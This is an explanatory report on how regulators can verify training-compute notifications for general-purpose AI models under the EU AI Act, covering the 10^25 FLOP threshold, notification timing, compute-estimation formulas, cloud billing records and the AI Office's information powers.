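# Checking systemic-risk notifications under the EU AI Act when cloud providers have no duty to report

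## What must be notified, and who holds the evidence

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since 1 August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The Act puts heavier duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are identified mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The developer counts these operations itself and reports the total to the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises these models. If the developer trained the model on rented computers, the firm that owns them has no duty to report anything, although its records would be an obvious way to check the developer's count.

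### The threshold

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step on a computer, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, using large amounts of data, and each adjustment uses FLOP. Chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second, but the Act's figure is a total number of operations.

Article 51(2) presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The Act classifies a model with such capabilities as one with systemic risk. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission defends compute as a measure because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that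 developers can estimate fairly easily, but concedes that it is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

The European Commission's general rule is that cumulative compute includes all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. This covers the large first training run (pre-training), later fine-tuning, and the generation of artificial training data. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Safety evaluations do not count, nor do exploratory experiments that only taught the engineers something. One job can therefore count while another on the same chips in the same week does not.

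One example in the guidelines is a model that took 370,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). Assuming the chips ran at half their theoretical peak speed, the Commission estimates that this took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, a developer would need about 5.6 million GPU-hours to reach the threshold, which is 10,000 chips running for a little over three weeks.

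That amount is no longer unusual. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update urged by experts and EU governments. Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold, which its web page for developers, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, describes as under review. Until the threshold changes, the AI Office should expect more notifications, many from companies well behind the leaders.

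### The duty to notify

Article 52(1) requires the model provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met". This wording is from the Commission's online text of the provision, *Article 52*, as of July 2026.

The model provider is the company that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. It need not be the company that ran the training. If company A commissions a model from company B and then markets it, the European Commission regards A as the model provider. For a consortium, the model provider is usually the coordinator. A developer outside the EU may clearly exclude the EU market when it passes its model on. If a customer then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU anyway, the Commission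 treats the customer as the model provider, and the customer would have to submit a notification about a training run it never saw.

Companies that modify somebody else's model can also have to notify. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If so, and the original was a model with systemic risk, the modified model is also presumed to have systemic risk and the modifier must notify.

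The two-week notification period can begin and end before training starts. According to recital 112, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, training takes "considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", so a developer can know early what the total compute will be. The European Commission therefore says that model providers should estimate the cumulative compute before the large pre-training run begins and, if the estimate meets the threshold, notify within two weeks.

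If a developer estimates on 1 March that a run planned for April will need 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the Commission's reading is that the notification is due by 15 March, before the run begins. An estimate of 8 × 10^24 would not require notification, but the developer would have to keep tracking the total. If its managers then approved another 3 × 10^24 of fine-tuning and data generation in September, the expected total would rise to 1.1 × 10^25, and the two weeks would run from the day they knew this. This can also happen after release, since the Commission treats further development by the same company as part of the same model.

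Under Article 52(1), the notification must include the information necessary to demonstrate that the model meets the requirement. Paragraph 32 of the European Commission's guidelines lists two items "in particular": the estimated compute in FLOP to two significant figures (its example is 2.3 × 10^25), and a description of the estimation method, including any approximations made where precise information was missing. The paragraph does not list invoices, training logs, the names of cloud providers or the dates on which the chips ran, so anyone reading a notification with only the two listed items has to take the inputs to the estimate on trust.

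Under Article 52(2), a model provider can argue with its notification that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The Commission strongly advises providers that do so to add other information bearing on capability, including the number of parameters and of training examples, which are also the inputs for an independent recalculation of training compute. The AI Office may therefore learn more from providers that contest the classification than from those that simply notify.

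A company that plans to object has a reason to understate its model's compute even when the true figure is over the threshold. When the European Commission weighs an objection, it considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, and a model at 1.2 × 10^25 looks further from the frontier than one at 4 × 10^25.

The developer of a model with systemic-risk status must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Developers of open-source models also lose exemptions they would otherwise have. All of this still applies while the Commission considers an objection. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

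### Models that are not yet on the market

All of this applies to models on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up text of the Act, defines placing on the market as the first supply of a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Providing access through an API, a download or a chatbot counts. The European Commission also counts internal uses that are essential to a product or service for third parties or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

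The Act does not cover a model that stays in the laboratory. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development until the model is on the market or in service, and Article 2(6) excludes models that exist solely for scientific research. A developer could train an internal model with 10^26 FLOP, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller model that it does release (distillation). The Commission's guidelines exclude the parent model's training compute from the smaller model's total, but include the compute used to generate private training data with the parent. The cloud provider's bill for the parent would be enormous, yet the developer could lawfully submit no notification.

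Article 2(8) is also hard to reconcile with the early deadline. If the Act does not apply to development before a model reaches the market, it is unclear how a company could owe a notification in March for a model it will not release until the autumn. Two definitions strengthen the literal case against an early duty. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, and a company still training its model has not done so. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

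But on that reading, the words "it becomes known that it will be met" would cover almost nothing except a model already on sale whose developer goes on training it, while recital 112 is plainly meant to include a developer in the middle of its first training run. The European Commission expects a notification from companies that are training, or planning to train, such a model "with a view to placing the model on the market". This is compatible with Article 2(8) if the exclusion exempts the work of development and the notification is treated as advance notice about a product. That seems the better reading, and the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on its guidelines. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the point.

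A notification that arrives more than two weeks after a model above the threshold went on the EU market is late under either reading of the law. One that arrives after training began but before release is late only if the Commission's reading is correct and someone can show what the company knew and what it intended to do with the model.

### Which dates apply

The notification duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce it, including through fines, since 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, model providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026, postponed many of the Act's other deadlines but did not change the timetable for the general-purpose rules, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes.

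Models in training on the starting date had no such transition. The European Commission expected companies to notify it within two weeks of 2 August 2025 of any model above the threshold that they had trained, were training or planned to train for later release.

Anyone alleging a breach therefore first needs to know when the model was first released. If a large model went on sale in June 2025 and the Commission has not been notified, that does not yet show a breach. It is also not always obvious which model is the old one. The later deadline covers a model's whole lifecycle, which the Commission takes to begin with a large pre-training run and to include everything the same company does to the model afterwards. An upgrade built on the June 2025 model can therefore keep the 2027 date, but a successor from a new pre-training run cannot, even if the company sells both under one product name.

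The AI Office began using its powers in late August 2026, when it sent its first formal information requests. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. According to the Mondaq article, one set of requests concerned safety, security and monitoring, and the other concerned copyright and summaries of training content. Neither description mentions declared compute.

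*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter of November 2026 from three civil-society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. They point out that the most demanding obligations rest on what companies declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including those about compute use.

### Where the records are

To test a figure from the hardware side, a checker needs to know how many chips ran, of what type, for how long, and at what share of their peak speed (utilisation), as well as which of that work counts. Who can provide this information depends on who owned the machines.

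With rented hardware there are two sets of records. The model provider has its training logs and configuration files. The cloud provider has what it needs to run a data centre and send a bill. What it keeps will vary with the contract, but in general the division looks like this:

| What the checker needs | Cloud records | Model provider's own records |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips | Yes, for capacity rented from that company | Yes, for every site |
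| Duration | Start and end of the rental, often including idle time | Start, interruptions and end of each run |
| Utilisation | Sometimes, and often only as the share of time a chip was busy | Training speed, from which engineers can work it out |
| Purpose of the work | Rarely | Yes, if the company labelled and kept its jobs |
| Work done elsewhere | No | Yes |

Without the utilisation rate, cloud records can leave it unclear whether a model is over the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If they show 7 million H100 GPU-hours, the total is about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilisation, which is over the threshold, but about 8.7 × 10^24 at 35%, which is under it. Measuring how often the chips were busy does not help much, because a chip can be busy all day and still do arithmetic at a third of its peak rate.

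Billing records also don't show what a customer used the chips for. A customer may use one block of rented chips to train a model in spring, evaluate it in June and serve it to paying users from July. The bill can look the same every month, although only some of those months count toward the training compute total.

Cloud records are still useful because they come from a company that did not write the notification, and because they can set an upper limit on the compute used. If a customer rented 2 million H100 GPU-hours and nothing else, the total is at most about 7.1 × 10^24 floating-point operations, even assuming a physically unrealistic 100% utilisation at the peak speed that the Commission uses for that chip. That is below the 10^25 threshold, whatever the customer used the chips for.

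When the developer owns its data centre, there is no cloud provider to ask, and the developer holds nearly all the evidence about the figure it declared. Outsiders may hold some records, such as the chip seller's invoices or the electricity supplier's meter readings, but these are less directly related to the training run than a rental record is.

A mix of owned and rented hardware may be the hardest arrangement to check. A developer might spend 6 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training in its own building, 3 × 10^24 at one cloud provider on synthetic data, and 2 × 10^24 at another on fine-tuning. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so a notification is due. But each cloud provider sees a customer far below the threshold, the two together account for less than half of the compute, and only the developer can calculate the total. The name on a cloud account may not identify the model provider either, because a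 subsidiary, a reseller or the contractor that trained the model on its behalf may have signed for the capacity.

### Three questions for the checker

The European Commission asks for an estimate of training compute that is, in the model provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. A checker is therefore looking for a serious error or an assumption that nobody could have held in good faith. Precision matters most when the estimate is near 10^25 floating-point operations and when the provider objects to the classification.

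Whether a company notified in time depends on what it knew and when, which even an exact compute figure can't show. The useful documents are the compute plan, the budget approval and the contract for capacity. Cloud records can therefore be better evidence of timing than of the compute figure itself. Suppose a company signed a contract in January for 10,000 H100 chips over 60 days, enough for about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP at half of peak speed. If it claimed to have discovered only in April that it would cross the threshold, it would need to explain why it had booked that much capacity. It might have an explanation, for instance that it had booked the chips to serve customers and later decided to use them for training.

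Finally, a company may have failed to notify at all. The checker then has no figure to recalculate and no description of a method, and may not even know which company to ask. The European Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but a model's absence from the list proves little, because the model may be below the threshold, off the EU market, or old enough that its developer has until August 2027 to comply. If the Commission finds an undeclared model, it can itself designate the model as having systemic risk. Such models are hard for the AI Office to find because it lacks a cloud provider's knowledge of who the largest customers are, which the provider has without needing to suspect any of them.

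## Recalculating the declared figure

The annex to the guidelines explains to model providers how to estimate training compute. A checker can follow the same steps: decide which work counts, calculate the total from the hardware or the model's design, and estimate the possible error. The European Commission lets providers use any method if they document their assumptions, so two honest companies could report different figures for the same training run.

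*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) examined these methods for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The Commission said when it announced the study in October 2025 that work by the same pool of experts had informed its guidelines. But the study does not represent the Commission's position, and it differs from the guidelines on points that can change whether a model crosses the threshold. A checker should follow the guidelines on those points.

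### What belongs in the total

The annex applies the general rule, that compute counts if it contributes to the model's capabilities, to particular kinds of work:

| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
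| Training the sets of weights (parameters) that the developer merges or averages into the model | Failed experiments, and research that only taught the staff something |
| Training existing weights that the developer uses as a starting point | Training the parent model used in distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score another model's answers |
| | Recomputing activations (intermediate results) to save memory |

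The European Commission describes the exclusions as examples and says that the list may change.

Discarded samples and failed experiments can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a developer uses 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to generate ten equal batches of mathematics problems and trains on three of them. If it classes the other seven as failed experiments, about 10^24 FLOP is left out of the total. If it compared all ten and kept the best, the seven look more like the discarded samples in the Commission's example, and all ten should count. The checker would need records showing why the developer dropped the seven.

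The scope of the exclusion for public synthetic data is also open to dispute, because the annex does not specify who must have generated the data or when it must become public. A developer with a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, including 2 × 10^24 used to generate synthetic data, could publish the dataset and claim a total of 9 × 10^24. The AI Office would have good grounds to object. The Commission's reason for the exclusion is that such data may be indistinguishable from other public data, but this developer knows exactly which data it generated and how much compute that took.

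Merging can produce a model over the threshold even if each of the models merged was below it. If a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two copies, trains each for another 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP and averages their weights, the merged model's total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Each copy's total, including the base, is 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the shared base once, which fits the guidelines because the developer performed those operations only once.

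Elsewhere, the study is more lenient than the guidelines. Erben and colleagues would leave out the generation of synthetic data that could also be used to train other models, although they acknowledge that a recital of the Act lists synthetic data generation as an activity that counts. When a developer assembles a model from several existing ones, they would count only the parent with the most compute. They would also let model providers skip detailed tracking of operations that together use less than 20% of the total compute. The guidelines contain no such allowance. It would matter near the threshold, because a developer that left out a fifth of its compute and declared 8.4 × 10^24 would have a true total of 1.05 × 10^25.

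The guidelines don't address the compute used to run a reward model. They exclude the compute that trains it, but during later training the developer also has to run it, perhaps billions of times, to score the main model's answers. Erben and colleagues would count this compute. The general rule also supports counting it, because the scores shape what the main model learns.

### Calculating from the hardware

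The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips.
- L is the time for which they ran, in seconds.
- H is the theoretical peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second.
- U is the utilisation, as a fraction of that peak.

One of the European Commission's examples is an image model that took 200,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips. With a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, the calculation is 200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5, or about 10^23 FLOP.

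If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. If it uses several types of chip, H is their average peak speed, weighted by the number of each type. That average is only right when all the chips run for the whole period. For example, if 5,000 H100s run for 10 days and 5,000 A100s run for 90, multiplying all the chip-days by the average peak speed overstates the total by about 75%, because the slower A100s are half the chips but account for 90% of the chip-days. A checker should therefore ask for chip-hours by type.

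The hardware method works for any training technique, so it suits a developer that trained in an unusual way, as well as one that measured its chip use well. Erben and colleagues prefer it for regulation for that reason, and because it is simple and reveals less about the model's design. It does not work for hardware that the developer can't observe. For example, if a company buys synthetic data from another developer's model through an API and keeps the data private, the guidelines count the compute used to generate it, but the buyer may not know how many chips that took.

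#### From FLOP to GPU-hours

The Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second for the H100. At that speed, one chip would perform about 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. Reaching the threshold of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes 10^25 / (3.56 × 10^18 × utilisation) GPU-hours.

| Utilisation | H100 GPU-hours to reach 10^25 FLOP | Chips needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.0 million | 6,500 |
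| 30% | 9.4 million | 4,300 |
| 40% | 7.0 million | 3,300 |
| 50% | 5.6 million | 2,600 |
| 60% | 4.7 million | 2,200 |

A company that wanted to stay below the threshold would find it easier to understate its utilisation than its number of chips, which appears on invoices.

#### What utilisation is realistic

Erben and colleagues put the utilisation of language-model training at between 20% and 60%. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data from memory and because some calculations cannot start until others finish. The range comes from a 2022 article by the research group Epoch AI, so it predates almost all the models a checker will assess.

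Figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B give a rough idea of the utilisation a more recent run might have achieved. According to Erben and colleagues, Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100 chips, using about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At full theoretical speed, those chips would have finished in 27 days. The study gives two to four months as the usual length of a modern run, which would imply a utilisation of roughly 22% to 45%. This range is inferred from typical durations, not measured from Meta's run, but it suggests that the 50% in the Commission's examples is on the high side.

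A checker who assumes 50% utilisation when estimating compute from a bill will therefore tend to overestimate it. That is acceptable for deciding which companies to question, but a finding against a company requires the utilisation it actually achieved. Frequent hardware failures are a weak explanation if the company claims a very low figure. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours during the training of Llama 3 reduced utilisation by about 1%.

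#### Lower-precision arithmetic

Chips can work with numbers stored in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less precise, but halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's peak speed. The European Commission counts all operations equally whatever their precision, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can reach the threshold in half the time on the same chips.

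The 989 trillion figure is for 16-bit arithmetic. An H100's peak speed doubles in 8-bit, so a run would need about 4.7 million GPU-hours to reach the threshold at 30% utilisation, 3.5 million at 40% and 2.8 million at 50%. If the checker doesn't know the precision, and knows only that utilisation was between 30% and 50%, the threshold could lie anywhere from 2.8 million to 9.4 million GPU-hours. Over the study's full range of utilisation, that widens to between 2.3 million and 14 million.

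The possibility of 8-bit training weakens the upper limit that a checker can draw from cloud records. The previous section's limit of 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP for 2 million H100 GPU-hours holds for 16-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit, the theoretical maximum is about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. At a more realistic 60% utilisation, the total would be 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still under it. A checker using only theoretical peak speed could rule out a crossing in either format if the customer's total were below about 1.4 million H100 GPU-hours.

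Training runs often mix formats, and the checker has to make sure that H and U refer to the same one. Suppose an engineer reports a utilisation of 60%, measured against the 16-bit peak, for a run that used mostly 8-bit arithmetic. If the checker multiplies this by the 8-bit peak, the result will be twice what it should be. When different formats share the same chips, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the smallest format, though they accept that this may overestimate the total. This is a reasonable way to get a cautious upper figure, but it would be unfair to treat that figure as a best estimate.

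### Calculating from the architecture

The alternative is to count the operations that the model's design requires. In its general form, this means multiplying the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. For a large dense transformer, the European Commission gives a shortcut:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the pieces of text (often parts of words) that a language model processes. A transformer is the standard design for language models, and a dense one uses all its parameters for every token.

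The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, in which the training software works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. A dense model with 100 billion parameters therefore uses about 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token and crosses the threshold after about 16.7 trillion tokens.

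D includes repetitions. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trains on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. If a developer gave the size of the dataset instead, the estimate would be too low by a factor of 164.

This method is useful before training begins, because the developer usually knows the planned number of parameters and tokens before it knows what utilisation it will achieve. It also lets the developer assign compute to each activity and separate the compute that counts from the compute that doesn't. However, developers often treat both inputs as trade secrets, and the method gives wrong results for some common kinds of model.

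#### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks but uses only a few of them for each token, so P should be the number of parameters used per token, called active parameters. For a model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.6 × 10^24 with active parameters and 5.4 × 10^25 with all of them. A checker who used the total, which is often the number in a company's publicity, would accuse the company of exceeding the threshold when it is well below it.

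The annex defines P as the total number of parameters. This is correct because the Commission limits the formula to dense models, but a reader who goes straight to the formula could easily miss that limit. Erben and colleagues explicitly state the rule for active parameters.

#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, something scores them, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the high-scoring ones. The 6 × P × D formula covers training on the answers but not generating them. Generation takes about 2 × P operations per token, because it needs only a forward pass, but the model may generate many more tokens than it trains on.

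Suppose a developer pre-trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. In reinforcement learning, the model generates 6 trillion tokens of attempted answers, and the developer trains it on 1 trillion of them. Generation adds 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and the additional training adds 6 × 10^23, for a total of 1.02 × 10^25. Without generation, the total would be 9 × 10^24, and the developer would see no need to notify.

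The annex does not name reinforcement learning. But the answers are non-public synthetic data, and the Commission counts the forward passes that generate such data, even for samples the developer discards. A developer would therefore struggle to argue that these tokens fall outside the rule.

How much this matters depends on the training technique. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20% of R1's training compute after pre-training. At the same share, a pre-training run of 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP would bring the total to 1.05 × 10^25. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Its search for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, several hundred times as much as training on that move. By contrast, the study estimates that one stage of training on preferred answers for Tülu 405B, a modified version of Llama from the research institute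 AllenAI, took roughly 5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is negligible beside the original model's 4 × 10^25.

#### Long texts and unusual arithmetic

The formula also leaves out some of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates each token to the others in a text. This computation grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, Erben and colleagues compare the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of less than 7%. They advise using a more detailed formula if most of the training is on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

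The guidelines treat the compute used for attention as negligible when a model has significantly more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Almost every model passes this test as written. For an input of 131,000 tokens, the bar is about 11,000 parameters, and every model near the threshold has billions. The Commission probably meant the model's width, which is the number of values it uses to represent each token. Until the Commission clarifies this, a checker should look at the actual lengths of the training texts.

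A developer might also argue that its model's operations should count for less because they use simpler arithmetic. Erben and colleagues suggest that for BitNet, a design that stores each parameter in a single bit, the 6 in the formula could fall as low as 0.16. They base this on how much less energy the operations use. But an operation that uses less energy is still one operation, so the AI Office should not accept a 38-fold reduction on this basis.

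### Comparing the two results

Erben and colleagues compared hardware-based and architecture-based estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend that model providers report both estimates and that the regulator use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), although an annex to the study recommends the harmonic mean. The Commission did not adopt the proposal to report both. A company whose two estimates are 8 × 10^24 and 1.12 × 10^25 can therefore choose the lower one, and neither of the two items that the guidelines list for a notification would reveal the higher one.

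Agreement between the methods can also be worthless as evidence. Engineers commonly work out utilisation from training speed: they multiply the tokens processed per second by the operations needed per token, and divide by the combined peak speed of the chips. For a dense model,

U = (6 × P × D / L) / (N × H)

If the developer puts this value of U into the hardware formula, N, L and H cancel out and the answer is 6 × P × D. The two methods then always agree, even if the developer has left half of its tokens out of D.

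A better check is to take the chip-hours from a separate source, such as invoices, and calculate the utilisation that the declared figure implies. Suppose a company declares 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and its invoices show 9 million H100 GPU-hours. The implied utilisation is about 20%, at the bottom of the study's range. The chips may have been idle for long periods or used for evaluations. But if they ran at 40% on work that counts towards the total, that total was about 1.3 × 10^25, and the checker should ask what they were used for besides the declared training. An implied utilisation of 85% would point to missing invoices, perhaps from another site, or to 8-bit arithmetic.

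Recomputed activations can distort this comparison. To save memory, a developer may discard the results of the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. If it recomputes everything, the chips perform about 8 operations per parameter for each token instead of 6. Counting every operation would then give 1.2 × 10^25 for a run whose countable total is 9 × 10^24. Utilisation calculated from training speed with the factor of 6 excludes the recomputation, so the checker has to ask how the company obtained its figure.

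Erben and colleagues suggest that a gap of more than tenfold between the two estimates would be evidence of non-compliance. This is far too generous for a model near the threshold, since a company could declare 9 × 10^24 when the alternative estimate is 8 × 10^25 and not be flagged. The same study cites earlier work in which the methods differed by at most a factor of two, which is a more sensible point at which to demand an explanation. Erben and colleagues also concede that comparing estimates cannot expose outright fraud if the company supplies all the inputs.

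### Why a bill cannot separate the work

A hardware calculation based on a bill includes everything that ran on the rented chips. Suppose a customer rents 8 million H100 GPU-hours and achieves 40% utilisation throughout, which comes to 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP. According to its own logs, it spent 6.2 million hours on training and private data generation, 1 million on evaluations, 500,000 on abandoned experiments and 300,000 on training reward models. Only the 6.2 million hours count, which comes to 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

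More detailed measurements from the cloud provider would not necessarily solve this. In reinforcement learning, the same chips may generate answers, score them, update the model and update a value function (an auxiliary model that predicts how well an answer will do), one after another within minutes. Training the value function doesn't count, but most of the rest does. According to Erben and colleagues, if two processes share a chip at the same time, current tools cannot measure how much each uses it. A developer could run counted and uncounted work on separate chips, but this might slow training because the chips would have to exchange more data.

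The architecture method can make these distinctions, but it depends on the model provider's own records.

### What the 30% margin allows

The European Commission allows a margin of 30% "of the reported estimate". A company that reports 7.7 × 10^24 may therefore have used up to 10^25, and one that reports 1.4 × 10^25 may have used only 9.8 × 10^24. If the estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, it is impossible to tell from the figure alone which side of the 10^25 threshold the model is on.

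Under the Commission's wording, the 30% margin is a percentage of the estimate, not of the true value. An estimate of 7 × 10^24 is therefore too low for a model at the 10^25 threshold, because adding 30% gives only 9.1 × 10^24. The same estimate would be good enough if the margin were 30% of the true value.

If a developer knows its chip-hours exactly and assumes a utilisation of 40%, the margin covers a true utilisation of up to 52%. That is generous when only one input is uncertain, but errors in several inputs multiply. If a developer understates its number of chips, running time and utilisation by 10% each, the true total will be 37% above its estimate, which is outside the margin.

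The margin sets a standard for estimates and does not raise the threshold. Article 51(2) refers to the compute the developer actually used. If a company honestly estimated 8 × 10^24 before training and its logs later show 1.02 × 10^25, its model is above the threshold. The company did nothing wrong by not notifying on the early estimate, but it has to notify once it learns the higher figure. The Commission says it allows the margin because precise figures are hard to get, for example before training is complete. It doesn't set a tighter margin for finished runs, but a company with complete logs will find it harder to defend a figure that is 25% too low as its best judgement.

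The margin also should not cover a company that leaves out work it knows it should count. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for training and 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP for generating private data, but deliberately declares only the training figure. The true total is 27.5% higher than the declared one, which is within the margin. A checker who sees only the two totals cannot distinguish this omission from an honest mistake about utilisation. The checker should be able to tell them apart from the company's account of its assumptions and uncertainties, which the Commission expects every model provider to document.

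### Which version of the annex applies

These rules come from the July 2025 text, which may no longer be the current version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two later dates for the guidelines on general-purpose models, 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. The firm's summary has the same 10^23 FLOP criterion for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, and mentions no change to how companies should estimate compute.

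According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission published the July 2025 text as a draft and would formally adopt it once it was translated into all EU languages. April 2026 could be the date of that adoption, and July 2026 could be a slip for July 2025.

The Commission may amend or withdraw the guidelines, and has said it will review them when practical experience or technology makes this necessary. The AI Office has also published answers to frequent questions. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that these cover how systemic-risk classification relates to the compute thresholds. Before recalculating, a checker should get the current text from the Commission and find out which version the company used. If the Commission had moved reward models from one list to the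 other since the company declared its figure, a figure that was correct at the time could look like an understatement.

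## Getting the evidence from the model provider

To get the records for a recalculation, the AI Office can request documentation that the model provider already has to keep, hold a dialogue with the provider, send a formal information request or evaluate the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses or gives false answers. These powers apply only to model providers, so the most direct way for the AI Office to see a cloud provider's invoice is to ask the customer who received it.

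### Documentation the company must already have

Article 53 requires model providers to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this documentation includes details of the development process, and providers must give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents, which include the computational resources used for training (such as the number of FLOP), training time, number of parameters and information about the training data.

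Most leading developers have also signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that includes a standard form for this documentation. The form covers the total compute, how it was measured, and the training time in both calendar days and chip-days. This information is enough to calculate the implied utilisation before asking the company for further records.

Agreement between the form and the notification is weak evidence that the figure is correct, because the company probably took both numbers from the same spreadsheet. A disagreement is more informative. If a company never notified the AI Office but its documentation gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the AI Office has little need to recalculate, because the company's own figure is above the 10^25 threshold.

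Developers of free and open-source models do not have to keep this documentation unless the model has systemic risk. This exemption is circular near the threshold. A developer that estimates its open-source model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP can conclude that it needs no documentation, so the AI Office would have no file to check the estimate against and would have to start by asking the developer questions.

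### Dialogue before a formal demand

The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a page of answers for companies, and says the AI Office may use its formal powers if these dialogues are not enough. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the AI Office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative. Article 91 also provides for a "structured dialogue" before a formal request, but the AI Office can skip it.

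The AI Office can resolve many doubts about a compute figure without a formal request. An engineer at the model provider can explain in one call whether the total includes the answers generated during reinforcement learning, or which peak speed the company used for 8-bit arithmetic. The AI Office can also learn which records exist and what the company calls them. Otherwise, it might ask for "utilisation data" and receive a one-page summary when the company has a record of every job.

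A dialogue warns the company before the AI Office has obtained any records, so the Office should ask the company at the outset to preserve its logs. Article 91 does not expressly empower the Office to order this, but a company that deletes logs after such a request will find it harder to claim the deletion was accidental.

### What an information request can reach

Article 91 of the AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, allows the Commission to ask a model provider for the documentation that the provider keeps under Articles 53 and 55 (Article 55 contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk). The Commission may also ask for "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" with the Act.

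Cloud contracts and invoices are not part of the required documentation, so a request for them must rely on the second category. The argument is that Article 52 of the Act contains the duty to notify, and that a company's contracts, invoices, job logs and utilisation data are evidence of whether it complied. The request can include invoices written by the cloud provider, because Article 91 limits who has to answer but not who wrote the documents.

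Article 91, which gives the power to request information, refers to compliance "with this Regulation". Mondaq describes the power more narrowly, as covering information needed to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55. Under that reading, a company could refuse to answer questions about its notification, since the duty to notify is in neither article. A checker should therefore quote Article 91's wording in the request.

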